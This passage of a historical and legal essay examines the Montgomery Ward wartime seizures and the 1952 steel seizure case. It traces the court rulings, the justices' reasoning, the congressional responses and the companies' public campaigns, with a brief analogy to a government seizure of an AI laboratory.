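The definition that Evans borrowed has the fault he was trying to avoid. It includes manufacturing and mining, so if "production" in section 3 had that meaning, Congress would not have needed to mention the other two. Congress also used the 1938 definition for a different purpose, to decide which workers the wage law protected. It was reasonable to protect a watchman or an elevator operator whose work helped other people make goods, but section 3 depends on what a place is equipped to do. And although the Board had to follow the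 1938 act when it set wages, Congress did not require the president to follow it when he chose what to seize.

The waste paper and war bonds show how broadly Evans read the statute. If selling a bond is production, it is hard to think of a business that the president could not have seized once its workers went on strike, and Congress could have granted that power in fewer words.

Sullivan was a little careless in calling Ward's a retailer "engaged solely in distribution", because he had just described its three factories. But section 3 refers to a "plant, mine, or facility" rather than to a company, and his description was true of the sixteen places the army held. His reading fit the words better. Its practical drawback was that the Board could hear disputes at businesses the president could not seize, so a large employer outside manufacturing could safely ignore the Board. Sullivan thought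 that problem was for Congress to deal with.

Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute in the Supreme Court. They may be right, since the justices had interpreted "production" broadly in wage cases, but *Endo* gave Ward's a counterargument.

### The property goes back and the case disappears

Ward's asked the Supreme Court to review Evans's decision. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, the day before it filed its response. TIME describes a general walking into Avery's office one afternoon that week to tell him that the army was leaving, presumably referring to the 11:59 p.m. return.

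The Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945) is two sentences long. On 5 November the justices agreed to take the case, vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment, and told the district court to dismiss the suit as moot. The suit was moot because the government had asked for a declaration about its possession of the company's property and an injunction to protect that possession, which had since ended. Evans's interpretation was no longer binding once the judgment was vacated, and Sullivan's did not come back into force because the whole suit was to be dismissed.

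The government may not have given up the stores to avoid a ruling, though the timing suggests it did. The war had ended, the Attorney General had been among those who wanted the army to stay, and the government stood to lose a favourable judgment. Its lawyers probably did choose the hour of the return with their filing in mind.

After ten months of litigation, Avery had no final ruling. The company might have been able to continue the dispute by seeking compensation for the government's use of its buildings, since returning them did not cover that use. An AI laboratory might similarly need a claim that remains after the government leaves, such as one over copies of its model weights that officials had kept.

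Judges continued to cite both opinions, though neither was binding. In 1948 the Seventh Circuit cited Evans on when a word means the same thing in two statutes, and another court cited Sullivan on the meaning of "produce". In 1949 the Supreme Court cited the case in a footnote to illustrate the "dire consequences" of violating a War Labor Board order, and noted that it had vacated the judgment.

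## The steel companies in court

The steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Sawyer within hours of the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled for them eight weeks later, on 2 June 1952. They won mainly because no statute authorized the seizure and because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize strike-bound plants. If Truman had used a statute that allowed seizure, the companies would probably have lost.

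### The first suits

Benjamin Fairless of United States Steel agreed to act as operating manager, but he told Sawyer that neither he nor the company was "acquiescing in this seizure in any respect whatsoever", and that they would soon go to court. John W. Davis, who argued the companies' case before the U.S. Supreme Court in May, read this reply to the justices. According to the Court's transcript, he said the other companies' presidents had answered in much the same way.

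The steel companies' protest helped them in court. The government cited Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of North American Aviation as a precedent. Justice Robert Jackson rejected the comparison, partly because that plant's owners, unlike the steel companies, had all but consented.

On 9 April Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem asked for a temporary restraining order, which would have stopped Sawyer until a judge could hear both sides properly. Judge Holtzoff of the federal district court in Washington heard the request that day and refused it. The suits went on, and by late April Judge David Pine of the same court had ten of them before him. Pine said the cases had changed materially since Holtzoff's refusal. He did not explain how, but he may have been thinking of wages, since Davis said Sawyer had announced three or four times that he meant to change them.

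The companies sued Sawyer rather than Truman because the Supreme Court had ruled after the Civil War that judges would not try to control a president. The government argued that the same rule protected Sawyer. Pine disagreed, because judges had often stopped officials who exceeded their legal authority, and he could stop Sawyer without Truman being a party to the case.

### Could money repair the harm?

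To get injunctions before a full trial, the companies had to show harm that money could not repair and persuade the judge that the president had no power to seize the mills. The government had good reason to focus on disputing the harm, because a judge who thought money could repair it could refuse the injunctions without ruling on the president's powers.

The government said the companies could recover damages in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the United States. It cited *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), in which a coal company had won compensation for the wartime seizure of its mine. Pine pointed out that the legality of the seizure had not been at issue in that case. He relied on an older case, *Hooe v. United States*, which held that an official who takes property without authority from Congress is not acting for the government, so the government would owe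 the companies nothing. They could not use the Federal Tort Claims Act either, because Congress had excluded claims against officials carrying out a regulation, even an invalid one.

The government's argument was partly self-defeating, because the companies could be sure of compensation only if the seizure was lawful, and they argued that it was unlawful.

Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, was less certain than Pine. He said only that earlier cases cast doubt on the companies' right to compensation, and he cited a 1949 decision as a possible exception. He also relied on the difficulty of measuring damage to a working business. Justice Felix Frankfurter noted that the steelworkers' union had described in its brief effects of the seizure that nobody could express in dollars.

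The government also argued that an injunction would harm the country more than the seizure harmed the companies, because a strike would follow at once. Pine was already sure that the seizure was illegal and doubted that he had to weigh the two harms, but he did so anyway. He said the government was assuming that the steelworkers would strike whatever the damage to national defence, that the Taft-Hartley Act would fail although nobody had tried it, and that Congress would then do nothing. Even if the strike came, he thought it would harm the public less than a court's acceptance of unlimited presidential power.

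That last comparison is hard to assess, because Pine was weighing ammunition for soldiers in Korea against public confidence in the Constitution. Frankfurter had a better answer, which was that a president who claims an unusual power will nearly always say that an important public interest requires it. If saying so were enough to stop a judge from examining the claim, judges could almost never examine such claims.

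Pine also saw no reason to wait for a full trial, since no new facts could change his view of the law. The government had urged him to wait but had opposed an early trial.

### The claim of unlimited power

Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge led the government's defence before Pine. He said the president had a "broad residuum of power", also called inherent power, beyond the powers listed in the Constitution and those they reasonably implied. In its brief, the government argued that nothing in Article II, which sets out the president's powers, limited his ability "to meet all emergencies", and that judges could not review his finding of an emergency.

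Pine wrote that the government's position "spells a form of government alien to our Constitutional government of limited powers". If the president could decide for himself when an emergency existed and then do whatever he thought it required, a judge would have nothing to review.

In a memorandum that Pine received on 29 April, the day of his ruling, the government tried to narrow its claim, saying only that the president could act in a grave emergency "such as existed here". Pine replied in a footnote that the basic claim had not changed. He was probably right, because the government still offered no rule for deciding which emergencies were grave enough.

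Baldridge had made the government's case harder than necessary. Truman had already told Congress, in his letter of 21 April, that it could reject the seizure. Baldridge could have argued that the president may keep the mills open for a short time while Congress decides. Chief Justice Fred Vinson later took roughly this position in a dissent that two other justices joined.

The government also relied on Theodore Roosevelt's "stewardship" theory, under which a president may do anything the nation needs unless the Constitution or a statute forbids it. Pine preferred the view of William Howard Taft, a former president and chief justice, that a president must trace each power to the Constitution or a statute. Presidents had seized property without a statute before, but Pine did not see how repeating an illegal act could make it legal.

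### From Judge Pine to the Supreme Court

On 29 April, Pine granted injunctions to every company except United States Steel, and his ruling set off a walkout. At the hearing, United States Steel's lawyers had narrowed their request to an order forbidding Sawyer to change wages and working conditions. Pine refused because such an order would imply that the rest of the seizure might be valid. He invited the company to return to its original request, and it evidently did, since the government soon had to appeal against it too.

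The United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (1952), sitting with all nine of its judges, voted five to four on 30 April to suspend Pine's injunctions until the afternoon of 2 May. The suspension would last longer if either side had by then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Judge Edgerton, who had ruled against Montgomery Ward in its suit over the War Labor Board's orders, was in the majority.

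On 1 May the companies asked the appeal judges to forbid any change in wages while the suspension lasted, and lost by the same vote. The government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* and the companies' own petition then asked the Supreme Court to review Pine's orders directly, although the appeals were still pending.

On 3 May the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 12 May. Frankfurter and Justice Harold Burton voted against taking it, probably because they wanted the appeals court to rule first. The Court's order that day left Sawyer in possession of the mills but froze wages, roughly what United States Steel had asked Pine for.

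The order protected the companies from their largest expected loss. Davis cited an estimate that the Wage Stabilization Board's terms would cost United States Steel alone more than $100 million in 1952 and $141 million in 1953. He also said that Truman had announced on 3 May, the day of the order, that he would impose new terms if the two sides did not agree that day. The companies won this protection a month before the final ruling, while the government still held their mills.

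### The statutes Truman did not use

The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May. Davis reviewed the seizure statutes that Congress had passed since 1916 and argued from them that Congress gives a president the power to seize property, and only for limited purposes. Solicitor General Philip Perlman conceded that no statute authorized what Truman had done. Three statutes had offered Truman other ways to deal with a steel strike or secure supplies.

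The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 applied to a strike that affected all or much of an industry and endangered national health or safety. The president could appoint a board of inquiry and, once it had reported, ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. After a 60-day cooling-off period, workers voted by secret ballot on the employers' final offer during the remaining 20 days. If the dispute continued, the president had to report to Congress and could recommend a new law.

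The government argued that using Taft-Hartley would be unfair, and would discourage unions from cooperating in future, because the union had already postponed its strike for 99 days and would have to wait another 80. It also argued that the procedure was too slow to prevent a stoppage. Davis replied that in a dockworkers' strike the government had appointed a board on the first day and obtained its injunction on the fourth, and that the procedure had taken five days in a non-ferrous metals dispute.

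Davis's examples suggest that Truman could have kept any strike short, at least at first. The complaint about unfairness was more reasonable, since the workers would have had to wait up to 80 more days on their old wages, but Congress had chosen to put that burden on them. Truman may also have been reluctant to use the Act because Congress had passed it over his veto in 1947.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed seizure. After consulting an advisory board, the president could order goods that Congress had authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. He had to tell the company that he was using this section. If the company did not fill the order in time, he could immediately seize and run the plant. Justice Tom Clark noted that the 1916 and 1940 statutes covered companies that refused an order, but the 1948 Act also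 covered any company that "fails" to fill one. The president could therefore have seized a steel company's mills if a strike kept it from filling an order, even if the company had not refused.

Clark thought the government could have used this section quickly, and did not need to order a plant's whole output before seizing it. In 1918 the War Department seized Federal Enameling & Stamping on the same day it served the compulsory order. The government never explained why it had not placed such orders for steel in 1952. One reason may be that the Act, according to Davis, did not deal with labour disputes, so Sawyer might not have been able to use it to raise wages.

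Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition equipment, but he had to take land and buildings through condemnation, the legal process for forcing an owner to give up property for compensation. The government called Title II "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. This objection was more plausible than its complaint about Taft-Hartley, because the government would have had to bring proceedings over mills across much of the country.

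Truman sent the steel dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board under another part of the Defense Production Act, which covered settling disputes by agreement. But Congress had not authorized a seizure if mediation failed.

### Justice Black's opinion

In his short opinion for the Court, Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that any statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment to the Taft-Hartley bill that would have allowed seizures in emergencies.

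The only remaining source of authority for the seizure was the Constitution. The government relied on the president's position as commander in chief, on the executive power, and on his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers where there is fighting. But he held that a president cannot take private property just to keep labour disputes from stopping production, even if the "theater of war" is now larger. He called this "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

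Justice Black thought the president's duty to execute the laws counted against Truman, because that duty assumes someone else makes the laws. Truman's order resembled a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and let an official make further rules to carry it out. Congress could have done all of this, but Truman was carrying out his own policy, not one that Congress had set.

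The government also pointed to earlier presidents who had seized businesses without a statute. Black answered that even if they had, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws.

This reasoning is clear but rather too simple. Officials often make rules that resemble statutes, and this is generally accepted when Congress has told them to. The order's resemblance to a statute therefore matters only because Congress had not authorized Truman to act, which Black had already established. Frankfurter joined the opinion but wrote separately that the separation of powers seemed to him more complicated and flexible than Black had made it appear.

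### Jackson's three categories

Jackson had been Roosevelt's attorney general, and he wrote that this experience probably influenced him more than the usual legal sources. He thought a president's powers vary with what Congress has done, and he distinguished three situations. The examples come from the notes to his opinion.

- A president who acts with the permission of Congress, express or implied, has the most power, because he can add what Congress gives him to what he already has. In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Court considered a statute that let the president act in foreign affairs. If a court strikes down such an action, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
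- When Congress has neither given nor denied permission, the president must rely on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both be able to act. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge review his detention, without permission from Congress. The Constitution does not specify who may suspend it, and Congress approved his action in 1863.
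- A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. He can succeed only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Franklin Roosevelt lost such a case in 1935, after he dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission contrary to the policy of Congress.

Jackson concluded that Truman had acted against the will of Congress. Congress had provided for compulsory orders followed by seizure, for condemnation, and for the Taft-Hartley procedure, and Truman had used none of them. The Court could have upheld the seizure only by ruling that Congress could not control the seizure of strike-bound industries.

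The government had not fully given up Baldridge's claim. Jackson quoted its brief, which defined the executive power as "all the executive powers of which the Government is capable". He replied that the framers would then have had no reason to list smaller powers, such as the right to ask department heads for written opinions.

Jackson was particularly worried by the argument that Truman could seize steel mills because the troops he had sent to Korea needed steel. Under that argument, a president could increase his power at home by starting a military operation abroad. Jackson also pointed out that, even in wartime, the Constitution allows the army to house soldiers in private homes only as a law prescribes. He found it hard to believe that it allowed a president to take whole industries without a law.

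Jackson suspected that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's constitution after the First World War let the president suspend individual rights. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain also fought both world wars with sweeping emergency powers, but Parliament granted them and could take them back.

His categories are useful mainly as a starting point for lawyers. They do not explain how to tell what Congress wants when it has not passed a law on the exact question, and the justices disagreed about this in 1952.

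### What Congress had meant

Frankfurter relied on the history of seizure laws. Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits on when and how a president could use the power. In 1947 the House voted down a proposal for emergency seizures by more than three to one. Senator Taft, co-sponsor of the Taft-Hartley Act, explained that if seizure were routinely available, whichever side expected better terms from the government would stop bargaining seriously. The steelworkers were in roughly that position in 1952.

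Frankfurter thought Congress had in effect told the president, "You may not seize." If he needed the power in a particular case, he was to ask Congress for it. Frankfurter conceded that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never challenged, could help define the president's powers. Presidents had withdrawn public land from sale 252 times in 80 years, and the Court had accepted this in the *Midwest Oil* case of 1915. But when Frankfurter looked for comparable seizures of businesses, excluding those made under a statute or during a declared war, he found only three, all between June and December 1941.

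Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but naval officers acting on the president's instructions seized one coming from a French port. The Court held the seizure unlawful, although Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power if Congress had passed no law on the subject. Clark likewise believed that a president had extensive authority in a grave emergency but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down for it.

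### Vinson's dissent and the Ward's seizures

Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, began with the war. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and Congress had approved enormous spending on weapons that required steel. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett had sworn that 35 per cent of one form of steel went into ammunition, four-fifths of which was going to Korea. The companies had not disputed the government's evidence of an emergency.

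Vinson argued that Truman was executing laws, not making them. Congress had ordered both the arms programme and price controls. A strike would have damaged the arms programme, and giving in to the companies on prices would have weakened the controls. Truman had seized the mills to preserve both until Congress could act. He had reported to Congress the next morning, and Congress had not objected. Vinson complained that the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy".

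Vinson also read the statutes differently from Frankfurter and found that none of them prohibited the seizure. Because Congress had allowed seizures in less urgent cases, he did not think it could have meant to forbid one that was essential to national defence. The companies admitted that Truman did not have to use Taft-Hartley, and they had not objected when he sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board instead.

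Vinson had a fair point that rejecting an amendment is not the same as passing a prohibition, since legislators can vote against a proposal for many reasons. But Frankfurter had better evidence of what Congress wanted, because in 1947 Congress had considered seizure as a way to deal with strikes and had chosen another method. Congress's silence after Truman's messages in April 1952 did not help either side much, since it had neither approved the seizure nor told Truman to return the mills.

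The Ward's seizure was one of Vinson's precedents. He cited Attorney General Biddle's opinion that Roosevelt could seize the company's property whether or not the War Labor Disputes Act covered it. He added that a House committee had called the seizure the president's "plain duty", assuming that the Act did not cover it. He also said that the appeals court had disapproved of Judge Sullivan's view that a president needed a statute.

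Frankfurter replied in a footnote that Biddle had based his opinion on the Act and that the appeals court had confined itself to it. He thought Biddle had later overstated the President's inherent power when defending the seizure before the House committee, out of "the ardor of advocates".

Frankfurter and Vinson were each partly right. Frankfurter left out Biddle's constitutional ground, and Vinson exaggerated what the appeals court had done, since Judge Evans had declined to decide the constitutional question. Evans's vacated judgment was a weak precedent anyway. If the Supreme Court had ruled on Ward's constitutional argument in 1945, one side in 1952 would have had a much stronger authority to cite.

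Vinson also supported his position by quoting earlier arguments made by two of his opponents. One was Jackson, who as attorney general in 1941 had defended the seizure of North American Aviation by citing the president's duty to keep the armed forces supplied. Jackson answered that a judge should not treat a lawyer's arguments for a client as authority, even if the judge had been that lawyer. He also said the earlier case was different because North American was already under contract to supply the government and its workers were striking in breach of their union's agreement.

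Davis, as solicitor general, had written the government's brief in *Midwest Oil*, describing the president as "the active hand" of the United States. Vinson considered it an excellent account of presidential power. But Davis had also written that a president could not disregard the expressed wishes of Congress on a subject within its control. This was close to the companies' argument in 1952.

### What won the case

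Six justices agreed that the seizure was illegal, but they did not agree that a president can never seize a business without a statute.

| Justices | Main reason for the vote | Could a president seize a business without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Truman had made law, which only Congress may do | No |
| Douglas | Only Congress can pay for seized property, so only Congress can authorize taking it | Not lawfully, unless Congress approves it afterwards |
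| Frankfurter | Congress had deliberately withheld the power in 1947 | Left open |
| Jackson | Truman had acted against the will of Congress | Perhaps where Congress is silent, but he distrusted the idea |
| Burton | Congress had prescribed other procedures and reserved seizure for itself | Left open for an invasion or attack |
| Clark | Congress had prescribed methods that Truman did not follow | Yes, in a grave emergency for which Congress has set no procedure |
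| Vinson, Reed and Minton | Truman was preserving programmes that Congress had ordered | Yes, at least until Congress can act |

The rejected amendment and the unused statutes therefore probably mattered more than Black's general principle. If Congress had never dealt with seizures or national strikes, Clark might have joined the three dissenters, which would have left the government one vote short. Truman's order had no time limit, and Frankfurter declined to say how he would have ruled on a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it.

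The breadth of the power the government claimed also helped the companies. Pine, Jackson and Douglas all worried about what another president might do with the same power. Douglas observed that Truman was using it to raise wages, but a successor could use it to hold wages down or control unions.

If a statute had applied, the companies would have lost their main constitutional argument. Black said Congress's power to authorize the taking of private property was "beyond question", and Jackson thought a seizure under a statute would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour. The companies would also have found it harder to show irreparable harm, because the government would clearly have owed them compensation.

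The steel companies could still have argued that Truman had not met the statute's conditions. Under section 18, they might have disputed whether he had placed a proper order or allowed enough time to fill it. Montgomery Ward had persuaded Judge Sullivan with an argument of this kind, that its shops were not equipped for production, but that argument would not have helped companies that made steel. Even under the War Labor Disputes Act, though, Truman would have had to wait for the strike to begin.

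## Appealing to Congress and the public

Montgomery Ward and the steel companies also looked for support outside the courts. Most Americans thought the first seizure of Ward's was a mistake, and both houses of Congress investigated it, but Roosevelt seized more of the company eight months later. The steel companies answered Truman on national radio and television and bought newspaper advertisements. Congress never voted to approve or end the steel seizure, so the companies got their mills back only when the Supreme Court ruled.

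### Avery's advertisements and the photograph

Avery had been trying to win over the public since 1942. When Roosevelt ordered him to sign the union contract that year, he took out full-page newspaper advertisements saying he was signing "under duress". Humphrey put their cost at around $400,000. Roger Lapham, a shipping executive who represented employers on the War Labor Board, called Avery's statement "a lot of half-truths". Ward's later sued the union's newspaper for libel, and Avery sued the magazine *Business Week* for $1 million over an article about the dispute. The judge called the second suit "absurd, simply absurd", according to Humphrey, who was unsympathetic to Avery.

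The photograph of Avery's removal in April 1944 cost him nothing and worked much better. *The Perils Of An Attorney General* (American Heritage, 2026) excerpts the memoir of Attorney General Biddle, who described the scene. Two soldiers linked hands to make a seat and carried Avery out with his hands folded over his stomach. One photographer had been accidentally locked out of the building, so he was in the street when they came out.

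Biddle thought the picture did more to rouse the country in Avery's defence than any argument about the dispute. He still believed the seizure had been necessary, but admitted that it had been "unnecessarily melodramatic" and that he was partly to blame. Waxman and Weitzman report that members of Congress also attacked Biddle's legal opinion, which the government had released on the day of the seizure, for claiming so much power for the president. On 28 April a Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler".

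A Gallup poll released on 6 May found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. TIME's *Polls, Pro & Con* gives the figure as 61 per cent and reports an objection from Charles Michelson, a former publicity chief of the Democratic Party. He found it almost miraculous that the public was already so sure about legal questions that lawyers would still be arguing in the Supreme Court. Michelson was defending his own side, and people can dislike a seizure without knowing whether it is legal. But the poll does not show whether respondents objected to the takeover itself or only to the soldiers in Avery's office.

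On 9 May, Roosevelt complained that the press and radio had not told the country that Ward's employees went on strike only after the company had defied the Board. He compared his critics to children who see things under the bed.

### The House and Senate inquiries

On 5 May the House voted 300 to 60 to set up a seven-member committee that would decide whether Roosevelt had exceeded his authority. Republicans held fewer than half the seats, so dozens of Democrats must have voted for the inquiry. The Senate had already started its own.

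The House hearings came too late to affect the first seizure, which ended when Montgomery Ward got its property back on 9 May 1944. The select committee's *Investigation of Seizure of Montgomery Ward & Co* (1944) records sessions on 22–25 May and 6–8 June.

The House and Senate inquiries seem to have reached different conclusions. Ramspeck (1944) submitted the House committee's report, *Investigation with respect to seizure by the Government of property*, which Chief Justice Vinson quoted in 1952 in support of Truman. Waxman and Weitzman think Vinson read too much into it, because the committee had avoided deciding whether a president could seize a business without a statute. They call the Senate subcommittee's report scathing. Congress left the War Labor Disputes Act in force after both inquiries, and Roosevelt used it against Ward's again in December 1944.

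### Why the government left on 9 May

Waxman and Weitzman attribute the quick return of the property mainly to the public's reaction, which was awkward for Roosevelt in an election year. The House vote, the poll and the government's departure all fell within five days, which fits their explanation, but there is no direct evidence that the reaction caused the departure.

Roosevelt had planned how to end the seizure before Avery was photographed. On 23 April he announced that the employees would vote on the union within thirty days, and he treated the vote as settling the matter. They voted after only sixteen days, and the government left that day. The public outcry may have hurried the vote, but the government would probably have left by late May without it.

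The government's lawyers may have had their own reason to return the property on 9 May, which was to avoid a possible defeat in court. Humphrey said in his broadcast on Friday 5 May that the federal judge in Chicago would rule on the seizure the following Tuesday, 9 May. The government avoided a Supreme Court ruling in much the same way in October 1945.

The War Department had never wanted to run Ward's, but its reluctance explains little about what happened in May 1944, because the Commerce Department was running the property then. That reluctance mattered more in the autumn of 1945, when the war was over and army officers were in charge.

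Roosevelt had won re-election by the time of the second seizure, and the government then kept the stores for almost ten months. This fits the theory that the coming election had made him cautious in the spring. But the dispute had also changed by December. It was now about wages and a contract, which an employee vote could not settle. Any protection that public sympathy gave Ward's in May lasted less than eight months.

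On 10 May, the day after Avery got the property back, he said in a statement that Ward's had lost it "by force and bayonets", and he demanded a court ruling on the seizure. Sharing History, a history blog, quotes the statement, which the Associated Press distributed and the New York Times printed. The court dismissed the case once the government had left, so Avery did not get his ruling.

### Randall's broadcast

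Truman announced the seizure in a broadcast on the night of 8 April, and Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, replied for the steel companies on radio and television the next day. All the major networks gave him airtime, according to a newscast script in the Marist archives. Randall accused Truman of making a "corrupt political deal" with the CIO, the federation that included the steelworkers' union.

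Reporters asked Truman about the charge the next morning, and he said he had no comment. One also asked whether the steel profits he had quoted on the air were before or after tax, and he refused to go into details (Truman Library, 1952). This was a poor answer, because he had made those profits central to his case against the companies.

Randall believed that executives should argue in public, and wrote in *The Responsibility of Management* (1953) that a businessman must know what he believes and "let 'em have it". He was a better advocate than Avery, who had offered reporters mostly defiance. But his accusation of a corrupt deal went well beyond the evidence. Truman favoured the union's side and had let it bargain through a sympathetic board, which does not prove that there was such a deal.

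### The companies' advertisements

The companies also advertised under the name "Steel Companies in the Wage Case", from an office on Fifth Avenue in New York. In an advertisement in The Oregon Statesman (1952) on 20 April, they called the Wage Stabilization Board a "packed court". The board had six members each representing unions, industry and the public, and the companies counted the public members as allies of the unions. They warned that a government that could seize steel could seize any business or farm, or "cattle off the range". This warning suited readers in Oregon, few of whom owned shares in a steel mill.

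The steel companies told readers who opposed the seizure that "your only recourse is in Congress" and urged them to write to their representatives. The companies themselves were already seeking recourse in court. They also offered readers copies of Randall's speech and a booklet of facts about the dispute, and ran the same text in a second newspaper the next day (Steel Companies in the Wage Case, 1952).

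The steel companies may also have paid for *How the Nation's Press Views Government's Seizure of Steel* (1952), a page of hostile editorials from around the country that ran in the Torrance Herald, a Californian newspaper, on 17 April. The Indianapolis News declared that the United States had become a "labor dictatorship". The page's introduction called the seizure the greatest constitutional issue since 1937, when Roosevelt tried to add justices to the Supreme Court. The companies made almost the same comparison in their advertisement three days later. Whoever paid for the page chose the editorials, so they don't show what most newspapers thought.

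Another statement of the industry's case, in the City of Torrance's newspaper archive, is mostly about money. It puts the cost of the union's demands at more than $1 billion a year and repeats the companies' denial about the $12 price rise. The companies had made record profits, so this argument was harder to win than the one about farms and cattle.

The evidence about public opinion is much weaker in the steel case than in Ward's. Truman claimed in a letter of 27 April, which the Truman Library reproduces, that most people who had written to him approved of the seizure. But people who write to a president may not be typical, and the companies were asking their own supporters to write to Congress instead. No one can therefore say how many people the advertisements persuaded.

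### Truman and the newspaper editors

At a press conference on 17 April, attended by members of the American Society of Newspaper Editors, Truman gave his opponents a better argument than any in their paid publicity. One questioner asked whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations if his inherent powers let him seize steel mills. Truman replied that "under similar circumstances" a president had to do whatever was best for the country, according to the Truman Library transcript.

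Many editors took this as a claim that Truman could seize their newspapers. The Courier News (1952) of Blytheville, Arkansas, collected their reactions the next day. E. K. Gaylord, who ran two Oklahoma papers, said such a power would bring the country close to dictatorship. Alexander Jones, the society's president, said by the same logic Truman could seize farms because food cost too much. TIME's *The Answer Man* reports that Truman's press secretary tried to repair the damage by calling the question "purely academic and hypothetical".

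Truman tried again on 24 April. According to the Truman Library transcript, he told reporters there had been "a lot of hooey" about seizing the press, and that the idea had never occurred to him. But when one asked whether a president's emergency powers had any limits, Truman told him to read his history. He also cited an ultimatum he said he had sent to Stalin as an example of what a president must do in an emergency. Later that day, a White House spokesman had to explain that there had been no formal ultimatum.

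Truman was still denying on 1 May that he wanted to be a dictator. His denials were probably sincere, but they did not answer the editors, who had asked what a president could do. Holmes Baldridge, the government's lawyer, also had trouble answering that question before Judge Pine.

### Why Congress did not act

The Charlotte News (1952) reported that Truman, in his message to Congress of 9 April, offered to cooperate on a law setting terms for running the mills but said he did not think immediate action was essential. The mills would keep running if Congress did nothing.

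Members of Congress who opposed the seizure tried several approaches:

- Senator Styles Bridges and a group of other Republicans sponsored a resolution about it. The Charlotte News quotes Bridges as saying that it raised the gravest constitutional question since the Civil War.
- Some senators proposed to forbid the use of money in a spending bill to run the mills.
- Three Senate committees studied the seizure, and some members of the House tried to impeach Truman.
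- Representative Kilburn of New York warned that the House might not renew the Defense Production Act unless Congress changed its section on labour disputes.

Senator Wayne Morse, a former member of the War Labor Board, introduced a bill that would have let presidents use emergency powers subject to some form of congressional approval. Truman declined to comment on it.

The ban on spending was probably the most serious threat to the seizure. Truman could have vetoed a bill that simply ordered him to return the mills, and his opponents would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. Vetoing a spending bill would have been more awkward, because he would have lost the rest of the money in it. Truman (1952) responded to this proposal on 21 April in *Letter to the President of the Senate*. He accepted that Congress could reject the seizure, but said it should also pass a law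 providing another solution. He warned that a long shutdown would immediately weaken the troops in Korea.

After this reply, senators who wanted to end the seizure had to say how they would prevent a strike, or risk being blamed for an ammunition shortage. The obvious alternative was a Taft-Hartley injunction, but Truman called that unfair to the steelworkers and had publicly pledged never to use the Act.

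Approving the seizure would also have made members of Congress uncomfortable. May Craig, a reporter who covered Congress, told Truman that members dreaded a move from written law towards unwritten powers. Truman complained that he had asked Congress for advice twice and had heard only that he was wrong and ought to be impeached.

The lawsuit gave members of Congress another reason to wait. Judge Pine ruled three weeks after the seizure, and by 3 May the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case. Members could leave the decision to the justices without voting for either a strike or a seizure. These reasons may not explain why any particular member held back, but together they make Congress's inaction unsurprising.

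### What the steel campaign may have achieved

The steel companies needed Congress only to withhold approval of the seizure, not to condemn it, because approval would have removed their main argument in court. According to the justices' notes published by Annenberg Classroom, Justice Douglas told his colleagues at their private conference on 16 May that the case would be moot if Congress acted.

Congress was already unlikely to approve the seizure, though the advertisements may have helped to discourage it. The House had voted down emergency seizures in 1947, long before Randall's broadcast. Bridges was attacking the seizure several days before the companies' advertisement of 20 April, and the proposal to cut off money was before the Senate the day after the advertisement appeared. Letters from readers could hardly have arrived in time to prompt either his attacks or the proposal.

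There is also no sign that the campaign influenced the justices. Vinson mentioned public criticism at the conference, but he thought the "howls" would have been louder if Truman had let the mills close.

On 10 June, eight days after losing in the Supreme Court, Truman asked a joint session of Congress for power to seize the mills, as The Charlotte News reported. Congress did not grant it, even though the steelworkers were already on strike, so members could no longer wait for a judge or assume that production would continue.

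## What each company gained and lost

Montgomery Ward kept the union rules it disliked out of its contracts, and it may never have paid all the back pay that the War Labor Board had ordered. The steel companies got a larger price rise and slightly cheaper labour terms than the government had proposed in the spring of 1952, but they first lost about 14 million tons of steel production to a strike. Resistance cost Montgomery Ward little money, while the steel companies probably did no better than break even.

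### Ward's contract, wages and back pay

Avery won the contract dispute, since he signed nothing and cancelled the union rules as soon as the army left. Ward's case illustrates Fairchild and Grossman's conclusion that plant seizure enforced labour policy effectively "for the duration of the seizure".

Avery lost the argument over wages. Employees kept the raises the army had given them, and TIME sarcastically called him magnanimous for not cutting their pay. In Detroit, pay rose from 39 to 46 cents an hour, an increase of nearly 18 per cent.

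The back pay is harder to trace, but the average of $227 that Ward's owed each Detroit employee fits the history of the dispute. By December 1944 Ward's had been refusing the Detroit wage order for sixteen months. An employee working 46 hours a week would have worked about 3,240 hours in that time, and a raise of 7 cents an hour would have added up to about $227.

Keller's column *Trade Union Notes* (1945), archived with Preis's work, reported that after the government won its appeal in June 1945, army officers announced they would carry out the Board's orders, including the back pay. The disputed amount was then $1,342,000, and by October TIME put it at $800,000. If both figures are right, the army may have paid the difference of about $540,000. But the stores it ran never made enough to cover the back pay, so it may have paid much less.

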